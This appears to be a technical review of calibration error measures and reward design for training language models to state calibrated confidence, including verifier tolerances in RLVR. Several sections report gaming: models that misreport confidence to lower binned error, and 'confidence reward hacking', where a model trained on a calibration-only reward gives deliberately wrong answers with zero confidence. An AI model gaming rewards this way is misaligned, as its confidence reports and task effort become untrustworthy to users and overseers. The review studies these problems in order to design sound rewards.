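Wide bins weaken the incentive to misreport but don't remove it. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025) report in *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* that, with n answers and m bins, an honest forecaster's error is on the order of √(m/n), while a constant report's is on the order of 1/√n. With 1,000 answers, ten equal bins, and beliefs spread evenly from 0 to 1, honest reports have an expected error of about 0.032, compared with about 0.010 for a constant report of 0.5. These figures assume that honest reports fill all the bins, but language models often cluster their reports on a few values.

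### Binned error as a training target

Some developers train on binned error directly. Ordinary bins make this difficult, because a small change in confidence usually leaves every answer in the same bin. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) describes soft bins, where each confidence belongs partly to several neighbouring bins and the error changes smoothly. *Sample Margin-Aware Recalibration of Temperature Scaling* (2025) uses 15 soft bins to adjust the confidences of image classifiers.

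A model trained only to minimise ECE can learn to give the same prediction for every input. A classifier that ignores its input and reports how common each class is can reach an ECE of zero, as *JUCAL* (2026) points out. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025), which studies process reward models, calls this predictor collapse. Training on ECE therefore requires another term in the objective. *Inadequacy of common stochastic neural networks for reliable clinical decision support* (2024) adds an ordinary log-score loss to rule out the constant solution. It also randomises the bin edges, because fixed bins made training unstable for one of its two kinds of model.

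Training on hard bins can also fail. *h-calibration* (2025) reports a test on two image classifiers. For one, the binned error fell on the training data but not on the test data, and for the other it stayed high on both. The paper suggests that a lack of useful gradients may be the cause. Reinforcement learning doesn't need gradients through the bins, so a language model rewarded for low binned error might find the constant solution more easily.

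### Removing the advantage of pooling

Hartline and colleagues repair binned error by changing how the gaps in each bin count towards the total. Suppose first that the bins are fixed, and square the summed gap in each one. If the outcomes are independent and the true probabilities are p, the expected square for one bin is

[sum of (q − p)]² + sum of p(1 − p).

The first term is zero for honest reports. The second is noise from the outcomes, and it has this simple form because the variances of independent outcomes add. So with fixed bins, honest reporting is a best response.

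The usual squared version of binned error also divides each bin's square by the number of answers in the bin. Noise therefore counts for less in a large bin, so the model still gains by pooling. In the two-question example, the expected error is 0.24 for honest reports and 0.12 for reporting 0.5 twice.

The repair is to leave out that division and divide the overall total by n² instead. The expected error becomes

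(1/n²) × sum over bins of [sum of (q − p)]² + (1/n²) × sum over all answers of p(1 − p).

Now the noise term is the same however the answers fall into bins, so a model can't reduce it by changing the bins through its reports, and the first term is never below zero. In the example, honest reports have an expected error of (0.24 + 0.24)/4 = 0.12. If the model reports 0.5 twice, the summed gap has a 0.48 chance of being 1 or −1 and is otherwise zero, so the expected error is 0.48/4, also 0.12.

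That is a tie, because one report is 0.1 too high and the other is 0.1 too low, so the errors cancel. But the model needs information that the two questions balance. Suppose instead that each question is equally likely to have a probability of 0.4 or 0.6, independently of the other. Honest reports still score 0.12, while always reporting 0.5 scores 0.125. Hartline and colleagues prove that honest reporting is the single best rule when the cases are a random sample and the forecaster needs one rule for all of them.

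The proof covers bins that depend on the reports or on chance, but not bins that depend on the outcomes. Not every choice it covers is useful. With a single bin, for example, a model could report 0.3 for half its answers and 0.7 for the rest, be right half the time in both groups, and score as well as an honest model. One better choice is to put equal numbers of answers in every bin and use more bins as the sample grows. Dividing by bin size then does no harm, because it rescales every bin equally.

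### The averaged two-bin error

Hartline and colleagues' main proposal needs only two bins at a time. Choose a boundary b at random between 0 and 1, put the reports below b in one bin and the rest in the other, and apply the repaired formula. The averaged two-bin calibration error (ATB) is the average result over all boundaries:

ATB = average over b of (1/n²) × {[sum of (q − y) where q < b]² + [sum of (q − y) where q ≥ b]²}.

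For the two questions, honest reports score 0.12 with any bins. If the model exaggerates to 0.3 and 0.7, the boundary falls between its reports 40% of the time. When it does, each bin has a bias of 0.1, which adds (0.01 + 0.01)/4 = 0.005 to the score. The expected score therefore rises by 0.4 × 0.005 = 0.002, to 0.122.

ATB can detect miscalibration anywhere on the scale with only two bins, because the boundary b between them moves across the whole scale. If a model is overconfident only between 0.6 and 0.7, the sums change as b crosses that range. Hartline and colleagues prove that, as the sample grows, ATB tends to zero for a calibrated model and stays above zero for a miscalibrated one.

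The random boundary also makes the measure continuous. With fixed bins, moving a report from 0.499 to 0.501 can change its bin and shift the error abruptly. ATB changes by at most six times the average movement of the reports, so rounding confidences to the nearest hundredth changes it by at most 0.03. That bound is loose compared with an honest model's expected ATB, which is at most 1/(4n), or 0.00025 for 1,000 answers.

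ATB is quick to compute. All boundaries between two neighbouring reports split the answers in the same way, so a program can sort the reports, calculate one value for each gap and weight it by the gap's width. For n reports, this takes time proportional to n log n, mostly for the sorting, and an approximate version takes time proportional to n.

The guarantee depends on independent outcomes. Suppose two answers rest on the same fact, so both are right with probability 0.4 and both are wrong otherwise. Honest reports of 0.4 always share a bin, and their expected ATB is 0.24. If the model instead reports 0.12 for one answer and 0.68 for the other, the bin boundary often separates them, and the expected ATB falls to about 0.195. A training batch with several answers to the same prompt could easily contain such pairs.

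### More than two classes

An image classifier may give probabilities for a hundred classes. Evaluators usually check only the class it rates most likely, comparing how often that class is correct with the classifier's confidence. Lu and colleagues show that this measure is not truthful even with the repaired formula, because misreporting the probabilities can change which class is checked to one that is easier to predict.

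Suppose there are ten classes, and for each of n images a classifier estimates a 50% chance of "cat", 40% of "dog" and 10% of "fox". If it reports these estimates, its top class is right half the time, and its expected error is 0.5 × 0.5/n, or 0.25/n. If it instead reports 10% for every class and the tie-breaking rule picks "fox", its top class is right 10% of the time, as stated, and its expected error is only 0.09/n.

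Lu and colleagues correct this by adding the share of wrong answers, divided by n. The honest report then scores 0.75/n and the evasive one 0.99/n. For a single answer, the corrected error is (q − y)² + 1 − y, which is one minus the reward that Damani and colleagues use to train language models. Lu and colleagues also propose a classwise error that is truthful without any correction. It applies the repaired formula to each class's probabilities separately and averages the results.

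They tested these measures on CIFAR-100, a standard set of images in 100 classes. One experiment trained the same small network 40 times on different amounts of data and saved many versions of it along the way. They adjusted each version's confidences with temperature scaling, which uses a single number to make all the probabilities more or less extreme. They then ranked the versions by calibration error and by the share of images they got wrong. These are the correlations between the two rankings:

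| Calibration error | 2,000 bins | 20 bins | 5 bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual confidence error | 0.972 | −0.009 | −0.277 |
| Corrected confidence error | 0.998 | 0.691 | 0.272 |
| Classwise error | 0.994 | 0.887 | 0.884 |

The usual measure ranks the more accurate versions as better calibrated with 2,000 bins but tends to rank them as worse calibrated with five, although the networks and test images are the same. This reversal did not occur in a second experiment with nine different networks, where the correlation for the usual measure fell only from 0.974 to 0.604.

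Lu and colleagues regard the reversal as an artefact of an untruthful measure. That is plausible for 2,000 bins, since there were only 5,000 test images and many bins must have contained too few for their gaps to cancel. It is less plausible for five bins, because bins that large have little noise. The more accurate versions may really have been slightly less well calibrated, and we can't tell from accuracy which ranking is right.

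The truthful measures also agree with accuracy partly by construction. One term of the corrected confidence error is the share of wrong answers. For a calibrated model, the expected classwise error is proportional to its average Brier loss, so a better-informed model has a lower error even if both models are perfectly calibrated. This follows from truthfulness, because a measure that gave both models the same score would leave the better-informed one with no incentive to use its extra information. The classwise error's stability across bin counts is still useful for comparing models. Lu and colleagues warn that their ranking guarantees require models that are already close to calibrated, which language models often are not after instruction tuning or reinforcement learning.

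### Forecasts made one at a time

Hartline and colleagues assume that all the forecasts come before any of the outcomes. But a weather forecaster learns each day's outcome before making the next forecast, and can use later forecasts to cancel earlier errors. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) was the first paper to study this problem systematically. In its example, days come in threes: one with a 50% chance of rain, one certain to be dry and one certain to be wet. An honest forecaster says 50%, 0% and 100%. By chance, it will usually rain on slightly more or less than half of the 50% days, which gives this forecaster some calibration error.

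A strategic forecaster can avoid it. If the first day is wet, they also say 50% for the day they know will be dry. If the first day is dry, they say 50% for the day they know will be wet. Exactly half of their 50% days are then wet, and their calibration error is zero.

Haghtalab and colleagues found large incentives of this kind in nearly every existing calibration measure. Their alternative builds on the smooth calibration error, which is the largest weighted sum of the gaps between outcomes and forecasts, using weights that vary gradually with the forecast. They compute it on a random half of the days and average over all possible selections. The forecaster no longer knows which past errors will count, and so can't cancel them exactly. An honest forecaster's expected error is then at most a constant multiple of the lowest that any strategy can achieve.

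Qiao and Zhao (2025), in *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures*, also want a low error to guarantee that people who act on the forecasts lose little. This requirement reintroduces thresholds, because a tiny difference in the forecast can change the decision of someone who takes an umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above 30%. They prove that no measure can combine this guarantee with a low error for correct forecasts of fair coin flips and approximate truthfulness in every situation. The conflict largely disappears if the true probabilities contain a little random noise, because they then rarely fall exactly on a troublesome threshold. In that setting, Qiao and Zhao's own measure is approximately truthful. It adds up the gaps for all forecasts below each threshold, takes the largest total, and again averages over random selections of days.

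*Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (Gokul, Hartline and colleagues, 2026) proves that no measure of sequential forecasts can be exactly truthful if it tends to zero for calibrated forecasts and not for miscalibrated ones. Suppose there are 50 fair coin flips and then 50 events that are certain to happen. If an honest forecaster gives heads a 50% chance on every flip and all 50 coins land tails, every forecast was too high. By continuing to say 50% for the certain events, the forecaster can end up perfectly calibrated, because half of the 100 events given a 50% chance will have happened.

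The chance of 50 tails is about one in 10¹⁵, so this incentive hardly matters in practice. Gokul and colleagues also construct measures that are almost exactly truthful. They subtract an allowance for sampling error from an existing measure, set negative results to zero, and add a small multiple of the Brier loss. The maximum gain from misreporting then shrinks almost exponentially as the number of forecasts grows.

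### Bias in the estimate

Binned ECE can also be a poor estimate of a model's true calibration error, even if nobody has trained the model to lower it. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) gives two causes. Opposite errors can cancel within a bin, which lowers the estimate, and sampling noise raises it. Suppose a model assigns 0.61 confidence to answers that are right 71% of the time, and equally often assigns 0.69 to answers that are right 59% of the time. The bin from 0.6 to 0.7 then shows no error, although every report is wrong by 0.10. The honest forecaster with 1,000 answers is perfectly calibrated, yet sampling noise gives it an expected binned ECE of 0.032 with ten bins and about 0.10 with 100.

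The estimate can therefore be too high or too low, as *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found in simulations, and the best number of bins grows with the sample size. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) notes that the noise becomes negligible only if the number of bins grows more slowly than the number of answers, and cites a proposal to make it proportional to the cube root of the sample size. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) instead estimates the error added by noise and subtracts it. This correction matters when comparing models, because noise can inflate one model's estimated error more than another's.

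Statistical bias in binned error matters whenever someone reads the number as a fact about a model, for instance in a safety report. The incentive problem matters when someone uses the number to train a model, tune its settings or decide which version to keep. A large sample helps much more with the bias than with the incentive problem. With fixed bins and unlimited data, the noise disappears and pooling no longer lowers the error. But an honest model and one that always reports its average accuracy then both score zero, so binned error still doesn't reward a model for telling its good answers from its bad ones.

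## Training language models to state their confidence

Unlike binned error, the usual RLVR reward of 1 or 0 does not depend on the confidence a model states. A model that gives its answer a 70% chance of being right expects a reward of 0.7 whether it states 10%, 70% or 100%, so every report, including the honest one, is a best response. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) points out that this reward does nothing to discourage confidence in wrong answers.

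### Guessing and abstaining

The one-bit reward also favours guessing. "I don't know" doesn't match the reference answer, so it earns 0, while a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 on average. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, propose a scheme that Tan and colleagues restate with a proof. A right answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer earns −t/(1 − t), where t is a threshold that the designer picks. A model with belief p that answers expects

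p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t),

which is positive only if p is above t. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points. Answering then earns 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 on average at a belief of 0.8, and 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2 at a belief of 0.7. With t = 0 there is no penalty and guessing always pays.

On the graph of payoff lines, abstaining is a flat line at zero, and answering is a rising line that crosses zero at t. The scheme therefore reveals only whether the model's belief is above or below t. Averaging over many thresholds turns the reward into one for a stated probability.

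### Adding a Brier term

Damani and colleagues ask for the probability directly. Their reward, correctness minus the squared gap between confidence and outcome, makes the model's belief p the best confidence for a given answer. But the model also chooses the answer, and it might do better with one that is easier to be calibrated about. At an honest confidence, the expected reward is

p − p(1 − p) = p².

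The expected reward rises with p, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its probability honestly. An answer with a 70% chance of being right earns 0.49 on average, one with a 20% chance earns 0.04, and a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0 earns nothing.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, with GRPO on two kinds of task. The first was 20,000 examples from HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two paragraphs. To create uncertainty, they removed neither, one or both of the relevant paragraphs, in equal proportions. The second was 15,000 mathematics problems from the Big-Math collection. They compared the result with the untrained model, with a model trained on correctness alone, and with several ways of adding a confidence to the correctness-trained model afterwards. The strongest of these was a classifier, a separate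 language model trained to predict whether that model's answers were right.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Accuracy on six other datasets | ECE on six other datasets | Maths accuracy | Maths ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 56.1% | 0.39 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 72.9% | 0.26 |
| Correctness only, plus classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 72.9% | 0.10 |
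| Correctness and Brier | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 72.7% | 0.10 |

(The "six other datasets" columns are for models trained on HotpotQA.)

The model trained on correctness alone seems to have claimed near-certainty for almost everything. On HotpotQA it was wrong 37% of the time, and its ECE and average Brier loss were both 0.37, as they would be if it had always reported 100%. The three figures also matched on the six other datasets, at 46%. Damani and colleagues asked this model for its confidence only after training, so its overconfidence was a side effect of training on answers.

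The ECE of 0.03 is less impressive than it looks, because constant reports can also have a low ECE. On HotpotQA, always reporting 62% would give an average Brier loss of about 0.235, compared with 0.21 for the trained model. Most of the improvement from 0.37 therefore came from learning the right general level of confidence, and a smaller part came from telling right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC also measures that ability. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. It rose from 0.50 to 0.69 on HotpotQA. In mathematics it reached 0.67, compared with 0.78 for the classifier.

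Damani and colleagues also tested whether the gain came from the reward or from prompting the model to reason about its uncertainty before stating a confidence. Without this reasoning, the model trained with the Brier term had an ECE of 0.09 on HotpotQA. Adding the reasoning to the model trained on correctness alone lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the gain came from the reward.

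### Deliberately wrong answers

If the designer drops the correctness term and rewards calibration alone, the expected Brier reward for an honest confidence p is 1 − p(1 − p), which is lowest at p = 0.5 and highest at 0 and 1. A model with a 70% chance of answering a question correctly earns 0.79 on average if it tries and reports its confidence honestly, but it earns 1 if it writes nonsense and states a confidence of 0. The score is strictly proper, but that doesn't prevent this strategy, because 0 is the honest confidence for a nonsense answer.

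Tan and colleagues call this confidence reward hacking and work out which rewards prevent it. Again let f(c) and g(c) be the rewards for a right and a wrong answer given with confidence c. They require three things:

- Higher confidence pays more if the answer is right and less if it is wrong.
- For a given answer, honest confidence has the highest expected reward.
- The expected reward of an honest report rises with the chance of being right.

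For smooth rewards, the weak version of these requirements, which allows ties, holds exactly when three conditions are met. The first is the standard condition for honest reporting, f′(c)/(c − 1) = g′(c)/c. The second is that the common value of these ratios, h(c), is never positive. The third is that f is at least as large as g as c approaches 0. If h is also negative everywhere, honesty and effort are both strictly best.

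The last condition stops deliberate errors. An honest report at belief p has an expected reward of pf(p) + (1 − p)g(p). The slope of this curve is f(p) − g(p), so it rises wherever a right answer earns more than a wrong one at the same confidence. Since f never falls and g never rises, we only need to check this at the bottom of the scale. In terms of the payoff lines, a proper score needs a convex upper edge, and a reward for good answers also needs that edge never to go down.

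This limits how much weight the Brier term can have. If its weight is k, the expected reward of an honest report is

p − kp(1 − p) = p(1 − k + kp).

Near p = 0 the slope is 1 − k, so k must be at most 1. With k = 2, an honest attempt at a question with a 30% chance of success averages a reward of −0.12, while a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 gets 0. A weight above 1 makes the deliberately wrong answer the better choice whenever the chance of being right is below 1 − 1/k. For k = 2 this is 50%, the same cut-off as in the scheme of Kalai and colleagues with t = 0.5. A designer who wants the model to abstain on such questions might welcome this.

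The log score has no safe weight if the model can report any probability, because the gap between f and g goes to minus infinity as the confidence approaches 0. With a weight of 1, giving up is best below a belief of about 0.65. With a weight of 1/ln 202, or about 0.19, the problem is limited to beliefs below 1/203. The models in the experiments chose among 101 confidences, the lowest being 1/202, so here a finite grid helped make the reward safe.

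Tan and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 under these rewards, without dividing by GRPO's standard deviation. This was its accuracy on some of their test sets, two of which are collections of mathematics problems:

| Reward | BigMath, hard | DeepMath, easy | HotpotQA-Modified, easy | HotpotQA-Modified, medium | HotpotQA-Modified, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 32.3% | 53.1% | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
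| Brier only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Correctness + log | 27.5% | 0.0% | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Correctness + 2 × Brier | 31.9% | 0.0% | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness + Brier | 31.2% | 51.1% | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |

When the reward was the Brier score alone, the model stopped giving any correct answers. By the end of training under rewards of this kind, it might reply "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. With a Brier weight of 2, accuracy on HotpotQA-Modified fell by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones. This would be easy to miss in practice, since overall accuracy can rise during training while the model stops answering a growing share of hard questions.

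The theoretical cut-off of 50% predicts the direction of these results better than their size. On BigMath, the model kept trying hard problems that it solved only a third of the time. On DeepMath, it gave up on every problem, including those it could have learned to solve. This may be because a model learns general habits more easily than it learns to sort questions by difficulty. Trying is the better habit if most questions are easy, and giving up is better if most are hard at the start of training. Tan and colleagues do not determine exactly when the hacking occurs.

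Meeting the conditions doesn't guarantee a strong incentive to try. With a Brier weight of 1, raising the chance of success from 0 to 10% raises the expected reward by only 0.01, compared with 0.10 under the correctness reward. A hybrid of the Brier and log scores, tested in the same experiments, meets the strict conditions but gives only about half as much as the Brier version for the same improvement. Accuracy on the easy DeepMath problems was 33.1% under the hybrid. The weak incentive may explain this, though the experiment doesn't isolate the cause. A Brier weight of 0.5 would raise the gain from 0.01 to 0.055 but weaken the penalty for misstated confidence.

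### The values that models use

These conditions assume that a model can state any confidence between 0 and 1. They also explain why, on a finite grid, the best report is one of the two grid values next to the model's belief p. The derivative of the expected reward with respect to the stated confidence c is (c − p)h(c), which is never negative below p and never positive above it, so moving towards p from either side never lowers the expected reward.

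Which of the two neighbours is better depends on h. Tan and colleagues constructed some rewards that punish overstatement less than understatement, which favours the upper neighbour, and others that do the opposite. A model that can state any probability has the same best report under all of these rewards. Even so, trained models tended to lean toward the side with the milder penalty.

In theory, a scale from 0 to 100 should cause almost no loss, since some allowed value is always within half a point of the model's belief. But models don't use most of the scale. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models for a confidence from 0 to 100 on questions about general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions. Each model used only 15 to 28 of the 101 values, and its three most common answers made up 78.2% to 92.1% of its reports. GPT-5.2 gave 95 on 42.1% of questions,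 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 on 68.4%.

The favourite confidence values of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 95 and 100 respectively, look more like habits than rounded beliefs. GPT-5.2 was right on 85% of the answers it gave with a confidence of 95, not much above its overall accuracy of 81%. If it had been rounding well-calibrated beliefs to the nearest five, it would have been right on between 92.5% and 97.5% of those answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right on 79% of the answers it gave with a confidence of 100, and on 78% of all answers.

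When Dai and Wang changed the scale to run from 0 to 73, between 71% and 83% of each model's reports were still multiples of five. On a scale from 3 to 38, up to 21% of a model's reports were clearly outside the permitted range. On a scale from 60 to 100, the models' reports didn't spread out to fill the range, and the middle 90% of one model's reports covered only 3.1% of it.

Some of the paper's figures are hard to reconcile. If Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers at 100 were hardly more accurate than its others, its confidence can't have separated right answers from wrong ones very well. The figures above allow an AUROC of at most about 0.57, but the paper gives 0.79. Averaging over three datasets may account for part of the difference. The clustering doesn't depend on these figures, and other researchers have found it too. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than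 Correctness*, had to exclude one combination of model and dataset from some analyses because over 98% of the model's confidences were 100.

Kumaran's main experiment casts doubt on whether the stated number represents a belief about correctness at all. Four models answered multiple-choice questions and rated their confidence. Later, they saw their answers again and chose either to commit to them or to say "I don't know". The ratings predicted this choice better than they predicted whether the answer was right. Ratings that measured only correctness could also produce this result, if models abstained whenever their rating was low. To test this, Kumaran removed the part of the ratings that the models' internal answer probabilities could explain. The remainder still predicted abstention but barely predicted correctness. If the number doesn't represent a belief about correctness, a reward has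 to change what it means as well as correct its level.

### Why clustering survives training

The models in both studies had received no reward for calibrated confidence. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found that much of the clustering remains under a Brier reward, even though a model with a belief of 0.3 loses 0.36 on average by reporting 0.9. Before training, three open models gave fewer than 5% of their answers a confidence below 0.5, and even their wrong answers clustered at high values. Wang, Luo and colleagues then trained one of them, Qwen3-8B, with the reward of Damani and colleagues. Its ECE fell, but its AUROC on the training problems did not rise. The model had mostly changed how often it reported each of a few common values, until its average confidence roughly matched its accuracy.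 On a hard set of mathematics problems, its accuracy was 39.1% lower than on an easier set, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

The explanation lies in how training updates a model. Treat the stated confidence as a choice among values c₁, c₂ and so on, which the model picks with probabilities π₁, π₂ and so on. Let uᵢ be the expected reward of value i and J the average over all values. The expected reward then pushes the model's score for value i (the number that determines πᵢ) by

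πᵢ(uᵢ − J).

Suppose the model's belief should be 0.3, but it reports 0.95 in 99% of its samples and 0.3 in 1%. Reporting 0.3 scores better by 0.65², or about 0.42, so the push towards it is 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.42, or about 0.004. If the model used the two values equally often, the push would be 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.42, or about 0.106, which is about 25 times as strong. The guarantee about neighbouring grid values therefore describes the best report on the official scale, but training mainly selects among the values the model already uses.

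Wang and colleagues widen this range before reinforcement learning starts. They sample 50 answers to each question and give each answer a target confidence halfway between the share of the 50 that are right and the answer's own score (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 60% are right, a right answer gets a target of 0.8 and a wrong one gets 0.3. The average target is still 0.6, so the best single confidence for the question doesn't change. They then fine-tune the model on equal numbers of examples for each target value. The model learns to state confidence from all the answers but learns reasoning only from the right ones.

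After this warm-up, training with the reward of Damani and colleagues gave an average ECE of 0.09 on eight mathematics datasets, compared with 0.14 without the warm-up. On eight non-mathematics datasets, the ECE was 0.18 instead of 0.31. The AUROC rose on both groups, and accuracy rose by just under two points. The warm-up also lowered calibration error with four other rewards, so the benefit doesn't seem to depend on the details of the Brier term.

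### Choosing a scale

If models use only about twenty values anyway, a shorter scale might lose nothing. Dai and Wang compared five scales on their six models and one older one. They measured metacognitive efficiency, which relates how well confidence separates right from wrong answers to how well the model does the task itself. A value of 1 means that confidence captures all the available information. These are the averages over the seven models:

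| Scale | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–20 | 0–50 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average efficiency | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.76 |

The 0 to 20 scale was best for every model, beating the usual 0 to 100 scale by 0.03 to 0.08. Dai and Wang tested two of the models at higher sampling temperatures, which make outputs more random, and the advantage stayed the same.

However, Dai and Wang's measure also quantises confidence, by dividing reports into high and low at a cut-off of 0.9 or 0.95 of the full scale. With a cut-off of 0.9, "high" means only 10 on the scale from 0 to 10, 19 or 20 on the scale from 0 to 20, and 91 or above on the scale from 0 to 100. Since most reports are close to the cut-off, where it falls on each scale could explain part of the difference between scales. Dai and Wang acknowledge that a measure without a cut-off would give a fuller picture. They also prompted finished models,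 without asking for step-by-step reasoning, so their results don't show which scale is best for training.

Wang and colleagues did compare formats in training. They trained Qwen3-8B with the reward of Damani and colleagues, with and without their warm-up:

| Format | ECE, maths | ECE, other | AUROC, maths | AUROC, other | ECE with warm-up, maths | ECE with warm-up, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
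| Low, medium, high | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0 to 9 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Steps of 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.33 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| Steps of 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.33 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.09 | 0.18 |

The results without the warm-up are identical for the two finest scales, presumably because both used the same trained model. Steps of 0.05 give 21 values, as many as a scale from 0 to 20. After the warm-up, steps of 0.05 had a higher ECE than steps of 0.01 on both groups of datasets, so the advantage Dai and Wang found for 21 values didn't appear here.

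Finer scales gave a better AUROC throughout, because three words can't rank answers as precisely as a hundred numbers. On unfamiliar tasks, however, the three words had the lowest calibration error without the warm-up, perhaps because a coarse top category limits how far a model can overstate its confidence. After the warm-up, the scale from 0 to 9 had the lowest error. A fine scale seems to help mainly when the model has learned to use it and the questions resemble those it trained on.

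### Subtracting the stated probability

A model can avoid number words altogether if it chooses from a short list of options and returns a probability for each. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) describes a reward for such models, used in an open reimplementation of a commercial one called Jev. The model samples option a with its own probability pₐ and receives

rₐ = yₐ − pₐ,

where yₐ is 1 if the option is right and 0 otherwise. A right answer earns more if the model thought it unlikely, and a wrong answer costs more if the model thought it likely.

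The ordinary policy-gradient update multiplies each reward by the gradient of log pₐ, which is the gradient of pₐ divided by pₐ. Averaging over the sampled options cancels that division, so the expected update is

Σ (yₐ − pₐ)∇pₐ = −½∇ Σ (pₐ − yₐ)².

This is half the gradient of the Brier reward, so on average the updates move the probabilities towards the model's true chances of being right. With a plain reward of 1 or 0, the expected update is Σ yₐ∇pₐ, which raises the probability of the right option. If one option is right 70% of the time, this update keeps pushing its probability towards 1. *Narrow Decision Models* therefore predicts that the plain reward will lead to overconfidence.

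The result holds only if pₐ inside the reward is treated as a fixed number, as the calculation does. An agent that compared expected rewards would not report honestly. If two options are right 70% and 30% of the time, giving the first a probability of p earns 2.4p − 2p² − 0.7 on average, which is highest at p = 0.6 rather than 0.7. The reward also fails if the model writes its confidence as text, separately from choosing its answer, because subtracting the written number from the outcome would make 0 the best confidence for every answer.

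Gan, Lee and Kang (2026), in *SanSi*, tested the reward on a model with 1.4 billion parameters. They used an ordinary supervised loss for the first 200 of 1,000 training steps. After that, the model sampled 32 answers to each question, and each answer's advantage was its reward minus the group's average. They left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation. With two options, that division would have hidden how far the stated probability was from the outcome. Where annotators had disagreed about a question, yₐ was the share who chose option a, rather than a label rounded to 0 or 1 by majority vote.

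Across about 10,000 test decisions, accuracy was 71.7%, compared with 72.0% for the same model trained with the supervised loss throughout. The ECE was 0.076, compared with 0.093 for the supervised model, and it was lower in all three training runs. But the model was slightly more likely to give a firm answer when a question lacked the evidence needed to answer it, doing so for 21.6% of such questions, compared with 17.5% for the supervised model.

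## Verifiers with tolerances and pass marks

A reward for calibrated confidence still needs a verifier to decide whether the answer is right. In most RLVR, that decision is the whole reward, so any rounding by the verifier affects how the model learns to solve the task.

### From an answer to a verdict

A mathematics checker turns a page of text into a 1 or a 0. It extracts the final answer, normalises it by removing spaces, formatting commands and the like, and compares the result with a reference. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) audits four such checkers. One of them first accepts identical text, then numbers within 0.01% of the reference, then expressions that an algebra program can show to be equal. A code checker runs the program on a set of tests and applies a pass mark, usually 100% of the tests.

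Xin tested the 0.01% tolerance by changing correct whole-number answers by one. The checker rejected all the altered answers when the reference was below 10,000 and accepted them all when it was 10,000 or more, because a difference of one is then at most 0.01%. If the answer is off by one, a length of 12,345 millimetres is probably still right, but a count of 12,345 arrangements is wrong. A fixed tolerance can instead be too loose for small answers. If it is 0.01, the checker accepts 0 when the true answer is 0.005.

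### Why a tolerance favours approximation

A verifier with a tolerance gives the same reward to every answer inside it. Suppose the tolerance is 1%, answers inside it earn 1 and others earn 0, and a model has two ways to multiply large numbers. Long multiplication gives the exact product 60% of the time and otherwise misses by more than 1%. Rounding the factors first, so that 487 × 613 becomes 490 × 610, lands within 1% of the product 80% of the time. Long multiplication earns 0.6 on average and rounding earns 0.8, so the model maximizes its reward by always rounding, even though rounding almost never gives the exact product.

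GRPO also favors rounding. Suppose a group of ten contains five answers from long multiplication, three of them accepted, and five from rounding, four of them accepted. Each accepted answer has an advantage of +0.65 and each rejected one −1.53, so long multiplication averages −0.22 and rounding +0.22. Long multiplication might have become reliable enough to beat rounding with practice, but the model practices it less and less.

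A small nonzero tolerance can avoid this. If rounding errors are spread evenly within ±1.25%, 80% of them fall within 1%, and 60% within 0.75%. With any tolerance below 0.75%, long multiplication earns more than rounding. But the safe value depends on the model's skill. Early in training, when long multiplication might succeed only 20% of the time, the tolerance would have to be below 0.25%.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) make the general point in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that the expected reward is the total chance that the verifier accepts an answer, regardless of how much of that chance comes from right answers and how much from wrong ones.

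### Right answers that fail

Checkers can also reject correct answers when the answer key is rounded. If the exact answer is 1/3 but the key gives 0.33, a model's answer of 1/3 is 1.01% above the key, so a checker with a 1% tolerance rejects it.

Xin measured this kind of error by rewriting 4,990 reference answers in ways that keep their meaning. Four checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites, though these figures aren't strictly comparable because each covers only the forms that the checker is meant to handle. Most failures had little to do with mathematics. Spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures in math-verify, a widely used library, at its default settings, and a full stop after a fraction was enough to make it reject an answer. Another checker rejected a quarter of the rewrites that swapped fractions and decimals.

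In practice, models also produce correct answers that the checker rejects. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a synthesis of 58 studies, cites an audit that found 38.5% of about 226,000 rejected responses were correct. When a group contains both accepted and rejected answers, GRPO makes a rejected correct answer less likely, so the model has to learn the format the checker accepts as well as the mathematics.

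### Tightening a checker

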